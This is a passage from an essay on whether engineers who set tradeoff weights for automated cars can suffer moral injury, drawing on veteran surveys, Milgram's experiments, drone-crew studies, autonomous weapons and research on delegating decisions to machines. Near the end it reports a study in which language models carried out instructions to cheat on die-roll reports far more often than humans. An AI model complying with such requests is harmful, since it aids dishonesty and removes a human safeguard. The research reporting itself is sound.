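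That ratio is hard to interpret because the two surveys used different scales, and the Swedish cutoff was 66 percent of the maximum score while the American one was 38 percent. Sweden also selects its soldiers strictly, most of these veterans had seen only light combat, and two-thirds of the people invited never answered. Even the exposure figures are uncertain. When Griffin and colleagues read participants' descriptions of their experiences, they set aside 279 as too vague or irrelevant, including "Personal goals that I did not achieve".

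One Swedish result bears directly on engineers, who are in no danger themselves when their software hurts someone. Of the 125 veterans who reported a moral event but no life-threatening one, none reached the cutoff. Of the 78 who reported a single event that was both, four did. Perhaps a moral violation seldom injures people who were never afraid for their lives, but the absence of cases could also be chance. At a rate of 1.6 percent, 125 people would produce two cases on average, and none about 13 percent of the time. There is also a hint in the survey that moral injury may not depend on danger. Veterans who had seen more combat had higher PTSD scores, but their moral injury scores did not differ significantly from those of other veterans.

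### What researchers still dispute

Litz, now one of the field's severest critics, argues in *Moral injury* (2025) that the science is immature and lacks both a governing theory and rigour in how researchers define and measure the condition. VanderWeele and colleagues cite a review that found 22 different measures in use with military populations alone.

Definitions of moral injury differ mostly over whether someone has to have done wrong. A widely used 2018 definition by Lindsay Carey and Timothy Hodgson requires a grievous moral transgression or a violation of the person's deeply held moral beliefs. VanderWeele and colleagues drop that condition and define moral injury as persistent distress from an experience that threatens a person's sense of what is good or right. Under their definition, an earthquake that destroys someone's faith can cause moral injury, and so can a dilemma in which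 every option seems wrong.

The broad definition easily covers engineers, but it may be too broad. Smith cites the anthropologist Tine Molendijk's warning about "concept creep", in which people apply a term to more and more things until it no longer means much. Smith would rather base the concept on objective principles of justice, so that a clinician could ask whether something truly wrong had happened or whether the person was distressed by a situation nobody could control. That question is hard to answer for tradeoff weights because reasonable people disagree about which weights are wrong.

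Experts also disagree about treating moral injury as a medical matter. Some of those interviewed for *Cross-disciplinary insights on moral injury conceptualization and care* feared that a diagnosis would make recovery the sufferer's job and hide the organisation's part in what happened. They added that moral pain may be a sign of a working conscience. *Moral orienting systems* raises the same worry about the new DSM wording. The worry is realistic for a technology company, which could pay for an engineer's counselling after a fatal crash but leave in place the process that let one person pick the number unchecked.

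### Testing an engineer's case

Anna, an invented engineer, works on the planner from the worked example. She sets the ratio between its two weights at 0.25 because that gives the lower expected toll. Eighteen months later, one of the cars encounters the situation she had in mind, takes path A and kills a pedestrian. The software has done exactly what she specified. The analysis below applies a model built for soldiers to a case that nobody has studied.

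Litz and colleagues require a transgression that "severely and abruptly contradicts" a person's moral expectations. Anna's choice of the ratio was not abrupt, because she ran simulations and entered a number as part of her routine work. The news of the death is abrupt, though, and they count learning about an act among the events that can cause moral injury. They also include subtle acts that a person realizes, on reflection, broke a moral code. Anna's case meets the requirement if the choice and the death count as parts of one event.

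The delay does not rule out moral injury, since Litz and colleagues allow the conflict to emerge afterwards and VanderWeele and colleagues accept a reinterpretation of something long past. It matters more whether Anna ever learns of the accident. She may not if she has changed jobs, or if the company settled with the family without telling the people who wrote the planner. In that case the process never starts, so who gets to read accident reports partly determines who can be morally injured.

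**The violated belief.** If Anna thinks a car should minimise total deaths, this death does not contradict her policy, because she expected some deaths. But she may also believe that she would never kill an innocent person, and many people hold both beliefs without noticing any tension until a death like this one. Griffin and colleagues observe that people can see their own conduct as a violation even when it met their profession's ethical standards. Their examples include health workers who ration treatment in a mass-casualty event, which is similar to what Anna did.

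Whether Anna has a moral injury depends on the definition. For VanderWeele and colleagues, a threat to her sense of her own goodness is enough. Carey and Hodgson's definition applies only if she comes to see the choice as violating her deepest beliefs. Shay's applies only if someone in authority betrayed her. If her manager had promised that an ethics board would review the ratio before launch, and no review took place, she would have good reason to blame the company and might suffer more from the broken promise than from the ratio itself.

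**Causation and blame.** The causal link is unusually clear in this example because path B carried no risk for the pedestrian, who would be alive if the ratio had been 0.30. It is less clear in real crashes, where the sensors may have detected the person late or a colleague's injury estimate may have been wrong. Engineers can rerun the recorded scene with different settings, much as the Tempe investigators simulated Volvo's braking system, so Anna might learn more about what would have happened than a soldier who fired into a dark building. But a rerun usually gives a probability rather than a definite answer, as it did in Tempe, and an engineer could brood over that for years.

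In the model, people recover when they can attribute what happened to extreme pressure that has since passed. Anna has no equivalent of a soldier's ambush to point to, but she can point out that managers approved the planner and someone else decided to launch it. She could conclude that she made a defensible choice within a policy many people accepted, or that she is the kind of person who treats people as numbers. The facts better support the first conclusion, but she may still reach the second. Litz and colleagues identify a general tendency to feel shame as a risk factor, so two engineers with the same ratio and the same crash could fare very differently.

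Guilt is usually more useful than shame because it prompts repair, and Anna has an option that hardly any soldier has, which is to change the number in every car. But if her original reasoning was sound, the change that would ease her conscience would also kill more people, this time passengers. She would have to make amends another way, for instance by working on earlier detection so that cars face the choice less often.

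**Withdrawal.** Shame leads people to withdraw from others. In Anna's case, the company's lawyers might have the same effect by telling her not to discuss the crash with colleagues, let alone the family. Litz and colleagues did not consider this kind of enforced silence, but it would cut her off from the conversations they think make recovery possible.

**Lasting impairment.** For Anna to have a moral injury, her symptoms would have to persist beyond a terrible month, and on the stricter accounts they would also have to disrupt her work or her relationships. Most people who go through a potentially morally injurious event do not develop a moral injury. Neither survey included engineers, so the 1.6 percent and 13 percent figures are not estimates for them. Drone crews are a closer comparison, although they often see the people they kill.

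So an engineer can have a moral injury as Litz and colleagues or VanderWeele and colleagues define it, and also as Shay defines it if the employer has betrayed a trust. Distance from the harm and delay before it occurs do not rule out moral injury.

### Regret without fault

Even if a review finds that Anna's choice was reasonable, and she agrees, she may still feel dreadful. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this agent-regret in his essay *Moral Luck* (1976), where he described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Any bystander would regret the death, but the driver regrets it as the person who caused it, and may feel a need to make it up to the family. His friends will tell him, correctly, that he was not to blame, but they would find it strange if he agreed at once and felt no worse than the bystanders.

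Unlike the driver, Anna knew some pedestrians would die under the ratio she chose. Williams's earlier essay, *Ethical Consistency* (1965), is closer to her situation. It argues that when two moral demands conflict, acting for the best does not cancel the demand a person sets aside, and the person can reasonably go on regretting not having met it. Anna owed protection to the pedestrian as well as the passengers and could not fully protect them all.

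Agent-regret is not in itself a moral injury. It can be in proportion to what happened, and people can work, sleep and love their families while feeling it. It might become an injury if a person went from thinking "I did this" to thinking "this is what I am", a change that Litz and colleagues consider very damaging. Reassurance may not help Anna much, because she already accepts that she was not at fault. Smith suggests helping people separate what was wrong from what they are culpable for, but Anna already does this.

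The scales measure a case like hers poorly. One MIDS item is "I feel guilty", and people with agent-regret might well endorse it because they have no better word for what they feel. The score would not distinguish an engineer who wrongly condemns herself from one who correctly understands that a man died because of a number she chose.

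## Whether distance from the victim weakens concern

Anna, the invented engineer whose tradeoff weight led a car to kill a pedestrian, was distant from him in four ways. She was far from the road, she chose the weight 18 months before the crash, she never saw or heard him, and nobody could have known at the time of her choice who he would be. Any of these might have made her care less. They are hard to study separately because someone far away is usually also out of sight and a stranger.

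The research comes from laboratory volunteers and military drone crews, so what it implies for engineers is inference.

### Nearness, sight and sound

Between August 1961 and May 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the most famous experiments on this question at Yale. An experimenter told volunteers to act as teachers and give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram counted how many teachers went all the way to 450 volts, and he varied the set-up 23 times. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results against his original data sheets. Six of the variants bear on distance:

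| Set-up | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, not crying out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner in the next room, crying out | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Learner in the next room is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Teacher reads out the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |

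Obedience fell by more than half between the first row and the fourth. Hearing the learner through a wall made almost no difference, and most of the drop came when he was in the same room as the teacher. That step changed two things at once, since the teacher was now closer to him and could also see him. When the learner was the teacher's friend or relative, he was no closer than the stranger in the second row, yet far fewer teachers finished. Knowing the victim therefore seems to matter a great deal, even when he is behind a wall.

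The last row is closest to an engineer's position. These participants contributed to the procedure while another person operated the switch, and nearly all continued to the end. When Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of the variants and adjusted for their other features, this indirect role multiplied the odds of full obedience by about nine, but that estimate comes entirely from one small group. The person at the switch was also working with the experimenter and carried on without complaint, which may have made continuing seem normal.

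Two other results complicate the comparison. The strongest influence in the pooled analysis was whether the experimenter gave explicit orders. When teachers could choose the shock level themselves, only one of 40 went to the maximum. A coder who implements someone else's number is more like the ordinary teacher, while a designer who picks the number has some of the freedom of the group that hardly ever went to the top. (That group had no reason to choose a strong shock, though. Anna had a reason for her ratio, which was that it cost fewer lives.)

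The experimenter's distance mattered too. In two variants where he left the room, nine and 15 of 40 teachers finished. *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (Medical Xpress, 2024) describes a re-examination by researchers at SWPS University that found the same pattern. Obedience rose when the experimenter was nearby and fell when the learner was nearby. Most engineers sit close to their managers and far from the people on the road, so if the result carries over at all, both distances would make engineers more likely to follow instructions that put those people at risk.

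Tape recordings of Milgram's experiments show that the experimenter often went beyond his script to press people to continue. Many participants seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, and Milgram's notes suggest that some variants were hard to take seriously. Such doubts could distort the comparison between rooms, because a trick is easier to suspect when the victim is behind a wall. Some participants who seemed callous at a distance may not have believed they were hurting anyone.

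Replications have had mixed results. The best-known is Jerry Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009), which stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point 70 percent of participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 percent in the matching variant of Milgram's experiment. This suggests that people still obey. But Burger did not vary the learner's distance, so the evidence on proximity rests mainly on Milgram's groups of 40 participants from the early 1960s.

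A later experiment varied distance directly, with ladybugs as the victims. Abraham Rutchick and colleagues showed 317 students a machine that appeared to grind up insects. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, each student received ten ladybugs in capsules and had to kill at least two to test the machine, but could kill all ten. Some students sat two feet from the machine, while others operated it remotely and could see and hear it over a video link. The machine was fake, and no ladybugs died.

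The remote students killed more insects than those in the room with the machine. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), a release from Rutchick's university, adds that it made little difference whether students believed the machine was in California or across the country in Virginia. Students who killed more also reported fewer negative emotions. Killing may have become easier with repetition, or the students who minded least may have killed the most. These results are weak evidence about killing people, because the victims were insects.

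Research on the duty to help strangers also suggests that physical distance itself does not matter. Nagel and Waldmann, in *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, point out that people usually learn of a nearby victim's need more directly, often belong to the same group as the victim and can help more effectively. In five experiments that separated distance from these factors, distance alone did not change how strongly people felt obliged to help. An engineer who lives in the city where the cars drive is therefore unlikely to feel much more obliged to protect its pedestrians than one who lives elsewhere, unless living there means seeing them.

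### Delay and not knowing who

Construal level theory, from psychology, could explain why a delay might weaken concern. It holds that people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, socially distant, or unlikely. The engineer's victims are remote in all four senses. If the theory is right, Anna would have pictured "a collision" where a witness would have seen a man and his shopping.

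The theory did badly in a large test. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 78 laboratories and 11,775 people. For each everyday action, participants chose between a description of its purpose and a description of its concrete steps. The researchers measured the effect in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small.

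| Kind of distance | Original study | 2025 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social closeness | No direct original | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | No direct original | 0.03 |

The negative result for social closeness ran against the theory, but it disappeared once Calderon and colleagues accounted for some answers sounding more pleasant than others. The experiments measured abstract thinking, not concern for a victim. They therefore weaken one explanation of why delay might matter, but they don't show that delay doesn't matter.

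Research on the identifiable victim effect examines whether people care less when they don't know who the victim is. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic let people donate part of a $5 payment to a hunger charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14.

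Later work found a much smaller effect. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley's *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (2016) pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between having an identified victim and people's willingness to help. That explains about a quarter of one percent of the variation in willingness. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023), Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated parts of the 2007 study with about 1,000 people and found no effect, although the donations were hypothetical.

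Given these weak findings, it would be rash to assume that engineers care less merely because their victims are statistical. The experiments are also about giving money, whereas an engineer who sets a weight is distributing danger. Milgram's results with friends and relatives don't contradict the weak findings, because a person's bond with a friend or relative involves much more than knowing who the victim is.

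Anonymity also has an advantage, because an engineer who doesn't know who will be in the road can't favour anyone in particular. Some of the Basel interviewees wanted to weigh the personal worth of the people in front of the car, and they would have judged more fairly if they had known less about them.

### Drone crews

Military drone crews are the obvious test of whether distance protects people who kill from distress. They may sit thousands of miles from their targets, in no physical danger, and go home after a shift. If distance alone dulled concern, they should be largely untroubled.

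Drone operators' rates of PTSD are fairly low but not zero. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and found that 47 (4.3 percent) reported a pattern of symptoms that fits PTSD. The paper gives a rate of 10 to 18 percent for troops returning from deployment. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) reports a somewhat higher rate than the 2014 survey among 715 Air Force crew members who had watched at least one traumatic event in real time. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, used medical records instead of a survey.

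| Source | Group | What counted as a case | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chappelle and colleagues | 1,084 Air Force operators | Symptom pattern of PTSD | 4.3% |
| Chappelle and colleagues | The same operators | Checklist score of 50 or more out of 85 | 1.6% |
| *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* | 715 Air Force crew exposed to trauma | Symptom pattern of PTSD | 6.15% |
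| Nelson and colleagues | 2,856 Army operators | Recorded diagnosis, 2012–2014 | 3.26% |

Much of the variation comes from how researchers count. Chappelle and colleagues' two figures describe the same people. An earlier Air Force survey found 5 percent above the stricter cutoff, about three times the 2014 result, and a review of Air Force medical records found that under 1 percent of operators were diagnosed with PTSD and in treatment. Operators may avoid doctors for fear of losing their flying status, or play down their symptoms in a survey their commanders encouraged them to take. Only 49 percent answered the 2014 survey, and a quarter of those who did had deployed to combat before flying drones, so some of their symptoms may have come from those deployments.

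*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attributes a rate of 8.2 percent to the Army study, which reports 3.26 percent, so even published summaries need checking.

The Army study has the best comparison group, other enlisted soldiers, of whom 6.87 percent received a PTSD diagnosis, roughly twice the rate for drone operators. The operators were younger and less likely to have been in combat, but after adjusting for such differences, Nelson and colleagues still found that their risk of diagnosis was 34 percent lower. Operators were also 35 percent less likely to be screened, which could mean either that fewer of them seemed unwell or that doctors missed more cases. Distance probably gives some protection against PTSD, a disorder closely tied to fear, but that doesn't establish whether it protects the conscience.

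In 2014, operators who had spent more than two years in the job or worked more than 50 hours a week were over twice as likely to meet the symptom criteria. Fatigue could explain both links as easily as killing could. These factors explained only about 3 percent of the variation, and nearly a third of the operators who did not meet the criteria had trouble sleeping, as would be expected of people on rotating shifts.

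In the 2019 survey, crew members had a higher risk if they had more often seen enemy forces kill civilian bystanders, or more often felt that they shared responsibility for a bystander's injury or death. Whether they had anticipated the risk to the bystanders made no difference. Engineers who set a tradeoff weight always anticipate a risk. Anna expected some pedestrians to die, and the survey gives no reason to think that expecting the deaths would have made them easier to bear.

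Until recently, there was little research on moral injury among drone crews. In *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of remote combat events among about 370 remotely piloted aircraft (RPA) personnel. Events that involved non-combatants or a sense of responsibility had the strongest links to moral injury. Personnel with more support from unit leaders tended to feel less betrayed.

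The study used the Moral Injury Events Scale, though, which measures only exposure. Colon Rivera and colleagues were therefore largely correlating one report of exposure with another, and the results can't show how many crew members have a lasting injury. No reliable rate of such injury among drone crews seems to exist. The researchers also suggest that people with the worst experiences may be more likely to leave, in which case a survey of serving personnel would miss them.

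### Far away but watching

The usual explanation for drone crews' distress is that they are far from their targets but watch them closely. WRVO (2011), an American public radio station, reported that crews watched the same ground for days or even months. They learned someone's daily routine and saw people with their families, and then might be ordered to shoot. Peter Lee, who conducted 90 interviews for a study of crews flying the armed Reaper drone, calls this a paradox of distance. In *The Distance Paradox* (2019), he describes sitting in on a missile strike and realising that everyone on the headset had stopped breathing.

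On this account, seeing the victim through a camera can restore the concern that distance weakens. *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021) goes further and argues that drones contradict the widespread belief that people kill more readily the farther they are from the target.

The ladybug experiment fits poorly with this view, because the remote students killed more even though they had a live video link. But they watched a grinder for a few minutes, while crews can watch a family for weeks. The time crews spend getting to know the people on the screen may matter more than the camera. Distress after a strike also doesn't prove that crews were reluctant beforehand. A pilot may care a great deal about the people on the ground, fire anyway because of an order, and suffer for it later.

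Xue and colleagues report that crews who fire missiles suffer more guilt, shame and brooding than crews who only watch, although PTSD diagnoses may not differ much. One source they cite, the Army study whose rate they misstate, instead compared drone operators with other soldiers, using PTSD screening and diagnoses. Their claim is plausible but needs better evidence.

Most engineers are as distant from the victims as drone crews are, but they don't spend weeks watching them beforehand. A developer of an automated car works with simulated pedestrians, and may see real ones only as labelled boxes in recorded sensor data. If prolonged watching is what troubles drone crews, engineers are likely to feel less concern while choosing a weight and less distress afterwards.

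That prediction is weaker for responsibility. A crew member or an engineer can feel responsible for a bystander's death without having caused it alone. But the crews had seen the events they felt responsible for, so the surveys can't show whether responsibility would trouble people as much if they knew of a death only from an incident report.

Some engineers do see the results. Those who investigate crashes may watch the same few seconds of video dozens of times, so their exposure is closer to a drone crew's than to that of their colleagues who write the planning software.

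### Would autonomous weapons spare soldiers?

If soldiers can suffer even at a distance, it is tempting to take the decision away from them too. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. The case for adopting such weapons for the sake of soldiers' consciences can be set out as follows:

1. Killing in combat puts soldiers at risk of moral injury.
2. The risk comes from deciding to kill or carrying out the killing.
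3. An autonomous weapon does both in the soldier's place.
4. Fewer soldiers will therefore suffer moral injury.
5. Armed forces have a duty to protect their soldiers from avoidable harm.
6. Armed forces should therefore replace soldiers with autonomous weapons where they can.

Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar (2024), in *A Taste of Armageddon*, accept that autonomous weapons could in principle relieve soldiers of the burden of killing, and ask whether this creates a duty to use them. They treat moral injury as damage to a person's character, which a just society should try to prevent. They then ask whether the weapons would reduce moral injury more effectively than similar measures, and whether using them for this purpose would be ethically acceptable.

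On the second point, Cappuccio and colleagues worry mainly about moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgment through lack of practice. A soldier who never has to decide whether to fire may be spared guilt but may also become worse at recognising when firing is wrong. They see this as the opposite kind of damage to character, and an armed force could protect its members from guilt while exposing them to deskilling. The argument has some force, but preserving moral judgment would be an odd main reason to keep soldiers killing people, and training and exercises might preserve some of that judgment.

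The second premise looks weaker than Cappuccio and colleagues' concession suggests. Litz and colleagues also count witnessing a wrong as a possible cause of moral injury. In the 2019 drone survey, crews who had seen enemy forces kill bystanders had more symptoms, although they had neither chosen nor caused those deaths. A soldier who supervises an autonomous weapon and watches it hit the wrong house would be in a similar position, and would also think that he or she might have been able to switch it off.

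In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms for emergency services and armed forces, Anthony Longo (2026) argues that operators can feel "tragic remorse" even when they followed every procedure and nobody holds them formally responsible. They may also come to distrust their organisation if they doubt that the system's criteria are fair. Longo adds that remote operators lack the moral permission to kill that soldiers usually feel when they are in danger themselves.

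That last point is in tension with the Swedish survey, which found no probable moral injury among veterans who reported a moral event but no threat to life. Longo also relies on studies of remote drone pilots. These pilots choose when to fire, or at least press the button, so the studies can't show how someone would feel after merely launching a machine that chose for itself. The fourth premise may still be partly true, since operators of autonomous weapons could suffer less often than infantry and still feel some remorse.

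Even if the fifth premise is true, it is not enough to support the conclusion. Armed forces also have obligations to civilians, and easing soldiers' consciences would not justify using a weapon that killed more bystanders.

### Whether the burden passes to designers

An autonomous weapon moves many decisions about killing from soldiers to the designers who define a target, choose the training examples and set the threshold for an attack. If soldiers suffer because they make such decisions, designers might suffer in their place.

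A soldier might be spared moral injury without any designer suffering it instead. The designer doesn't see the strike, may never hear of it, and can point to many other people who contributed. Longo describes how designers can say they only built an early framework, while the operators say the system acted by itself. A wrongful death could then leave nobody involved feeling guilty, which is in one respect worse than a soldier's guilt, because nobody would feel pressure to change the system.

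The closest evidence on designers' own distress is one man's recollection. The source who was bothered by Lavender's training data had seen how the team chose it and could work out the consequences without watching a strike. His unease shows that distance does not always prevent concern, but it doesn't show how common such unease is or whether it lasts.

A useful study would use one of the newer moral injury scales to compare engineers who regularly review footage of deaths and injuries with colleagues on the same product who don't. It could also record whether the first group chooses different weights. A company that wants its engineers to keep pedestrians in mind has some reason to show them such footage, but the drone surveys suggest that doing so would harm the health of a few of them.

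## Deciding in advance and through a machine

Anna, the invented engineer, chose her ratio long before anyone was in danger, and a car acted on it. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied both deciding in advance and acting through a machine in experiments with ordinary volunteers. People who programmed a machine in advance became more considerate in one set of experiments, but people who gave a machine instructions cheated more in another.

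### Programming a car to cooperate

In 2019 Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch published five experiments with 1,225 volunteers. The first four were about cars but involved no risk of injury. Players decided whether to run the air conditioning, which made the player more comfortable at the environment's expense.

The first experiment had 96 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* Each played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with three other people. In this game, each player does better by being selfish whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all are selfish. Half the participants decided whether to turn on the air conditioning each time the simulated car stopped, and the other half programmed the car beforehand. The programmers were more likely to leave the air conditioning off, however selfish or selfless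 they considered themselves.

Carne summarises the other four experiments in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*. One traced the effect to the selfish short-term reward, which mattered less to people who were programming. The effect persisted when participants could reprogram the car during the game, and also in an abstract version without cars. Participants also adjusted their programs according to how other players had treated them.

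"We were surprised by these findings," Gratch said in the Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019). The researchers had expected the opposite because earlier studies had found that people who act through a human intermediary often become more selfish, and Gratch thought artificial representatives might have the same effect.

The result should not have been very surprising, because the same three researchers had already found something similar. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) gave participants 20 tickets for a $30 lottery and asked how many they would offer to a stranger. People who programmed a software agent to make the offer gave 7.22 tickets on average, while those who made it themselves gave 6.39. The difference is less than one ticket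 and is barely statistically significant.

In the next experiment, participants were offered only two or three of 20 tickets. Those who had programmed an agent accepted 39 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for those who answered in person. De Melo and colleagues count a rejection as concern for fairness, since the person gives up tickets to uphold an even split, but this is fairness towards oneself. In a later negotiation over mobile phones against a stubborn opponent, people who had trained an agent reached agreement 23 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for people who negotiated directly. Their last demand was also higher, averaging 484 points out of a possible 760, compared with 307. They may have been acting on principle or simply bargaining hard. Only the first of the four experiments shows people giving more to somebody else.

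The programmers in the second experiment also felt more distant from the other player than the people who answered directly did, but they cared no less about fairness. This suggests that distance doesn't make people careless about fairness.

Delegating to an agent may help groups too. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) put people in groups of six and gave each person 40 units of play money. Over ten rounds, each group had to pay 120 units into a common pot or face a 90 percent chance of losing whatever its members had kept. Eight of 12 groups succeeded when people played for themselves, 13 of 15 when they picked a ready-made agent to play for them, and seven of eight when they customised one. With so few groups, chance could easily explain the gap. Fernández Domingos and colleagues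 suggest that an agent works as a commitment device, because its owner can't back out after seeing others hold back.

### Asking a machine to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler task. Every participant saw the same ten die rolls on a screen, reported them, and earned one cent per point reported. The rolls added up to 35, and reporting ten sixes would have earned 60 cents, so the most anyone could gain by lying was 25 cents.

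In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to instruct a machine to report them, using an explicit rule, training examples or a broad goal.

| How the participant reported | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Every report matched the roll | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | Every rule gave the true number | About 75% |
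| By choosing one of three sets of training data | Choosing the accurate set | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | Choosing "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half chose to delegate, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study. The first study's result can't be explained by dishonest people choosing to delegate, because the researchers assigned people to the machine in that study.

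The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, describes "a notable decline in dishonesty" when people wrote explicit rules, but the paper reports that cheating rose from about 5 percent to about 25 percent. Köbis and colleagues had not anticipated this increase because they expected people to find spelling out a lie as uncomfortable as telling one.

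Random turning doesn't explain the low rate of honesty with the dial, although it would produce almost the same figure. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random would be honest 14 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent in the table. But between a third and a half of the people who cheated with the dial chose the extreme setting, "maximize profit", about two or three times as many as chance would produce. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. Still, the 15 percent figure doesn't show how far people cheated, because a participant who moved the dial one notch from accuracy counts as a cheat just like one who chose maximum profit.

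The researchers also asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt, and found no clear pattern in the answers. So although participants behaved worse when they acted through a machine, the experiments don't show that they felt less guilty about it.

Later studies let participants write instructions in ordinary language, either for a chatbot or for another person. In the die-roll task, participants asked for no more cheating from the machine than from the person. In a second task, they earned money and had to declare it for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they told machines to declare 82.9 percent of the income and people to declare 85.0 percent, a small difference.

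The recipients' responses differed much more than the instructions did. When told to cheat fully, human recipients complied in roughly 25 to 40 percent of cases, although complying paid better. The four language models in the study, which newer ones have since replaced, complied in roughly 60 to 95 percent. A company can therefore lose the safeguard of a reluctant human coder when its designers instruct a machine directly.

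### Why the results differ

Time to reflect may reconcile these results. A driver at a red light on a hot day wants cool air now, whereas someone programming the car at a desk can weigh that comfort against its downsides. De Melo and colleagues tested part of this idea in their third experiment by removing the machine. Some participants wrote down in advance whether they would accept each possible offer, a procedure economists call the strategy method. They accepted unfair offers 46 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for people who programmed an agent and 60 percent for those who answered on the spot. At least in this game, deciding in advance accounted for the whole effect of programming an agent.

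The theory behind this is less secure. De Melo and colleagues suggest that construal level theory explains it, but that theory did badly in the 78-laboratory replication. They also mention that Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness had earlier found that the strategy method made no difference in a prisoner's dilemma. The air-conditioning game was a prisoner's dilemma too, so advance choice alone may not account for the 2019 results. *Future Lock-In* (2008), by Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman, gives the general idea some independent support. They found that people were more willing to choose what they thought they should do over what they wanted to do when the choice would take effect later.

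Reflection can't explain the die-roll results. Participants who wrote a rule for each roll were using the strategy method in all but name, and they cheated more than people who reported one roll at a time. (With 95 percent of people honest in person, there was hardly any room for advance choice to improve matters, but it should not have made them worse.)

The explicitness of the instructions explains more. People were less honest when they instructed the machine through examples rather than rules, and least honest when they only set a goal. A person who turns a dial towards profit never has to write "report a six when the die shows a one", and can half believe that the machine worked out the lie by itself. In the lottery-ticket experiments, by contrast, participants typed in the exact offer or ticked "accept" or "reject", so the agent had no discretion. The exception was the phone negotiation,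 where participants taught the agent with examples. They also bargained hardest there, although that may be because the opponent was stingy.

But explicitness doesn't explain why a quarter of the people who wrote rules cheated. Perhaps it is easier to fill in a table once than to lie several times, for example by seeing a three and reporting a six. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The kind of temptation probably matters most. Air conditioning is tempting when people are hot, and less so when they decide at another time. Twenty-five cents are worth the same to someone who decides in advance. The games also differ in who loses, since a selfish player in the air-conditioning game harms the other three players, whereas a cheat in the die-roll game takes a few cents from a research budget. On this reading, the two findings are compatible. Deciding in advance protects people from temptations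 they feel only in the moment, but not from those that last. Giving a machine loose instructions then makes the lasting temptations easier to give in to.

In an emergency, a driver may be tempted by the instinct to save his or her own life. Anna was not in the car, so she could give the pedestrian's safety its full weight without fearing for herself. But she faced other temptations at her desk, because a planner that brakes for every doubtful shadow gives an unpleasant ride, and one that needs another month of testing misses its launch date. If the die-roll results carry over, an engineer would find it harder to write "accept this much extra risk to pedestrians for a smoother ride" than to raise a setting called comfort. This is an inference, since none of these experiments involved engineers or physical danger.

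### Deciding alongside a computer

Some machines share a decision with a person instead of carrying it out afterwards. Oliver Kirchkamp and Christina Strobel studied this arrangement in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2019). Two decision-makers jointly divided money between themselves and others, and the second was either a human or a computer. The kind of partner made no significant difference to how selfishly people chose, or to how guilty or responsible they felt.

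*Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral Decisions, Agency, and Responsibility* (Salatino and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to life-and-death decisions. Military cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack when enemies were present and bystanders might be at risk. They worked alone, with an AI that favoured attacking, or with a cautious one. In the morally difficult cases, the AI shifted their decisions towards its advice.

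Salatino and colleagues also measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome, in two ways. Indirectly, they used the cadets' estimates of the time between an action and its result, which tends to seem shorter when people feel they caused the result. By this measure, the cadets' sense of agency was stronger in the morally difficult cases than in the others. More directly, they asked the cadets how responsible they felt, and the cadets reported less responsibility when either AI was helping. So a person may sense that an act was his own and still say that someone else was partly responsible for it. Psychologists dispute what the time estimates measure, and the cadets' own reports are easier to interpret.

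Kirchkamp and Strobel compared a machine partner with a human one, while Salatino and colleagues compared having an AI with having none, so their results need not conflict. A machine may reduce a person's sense of responsibility about as much as a human colleague would.

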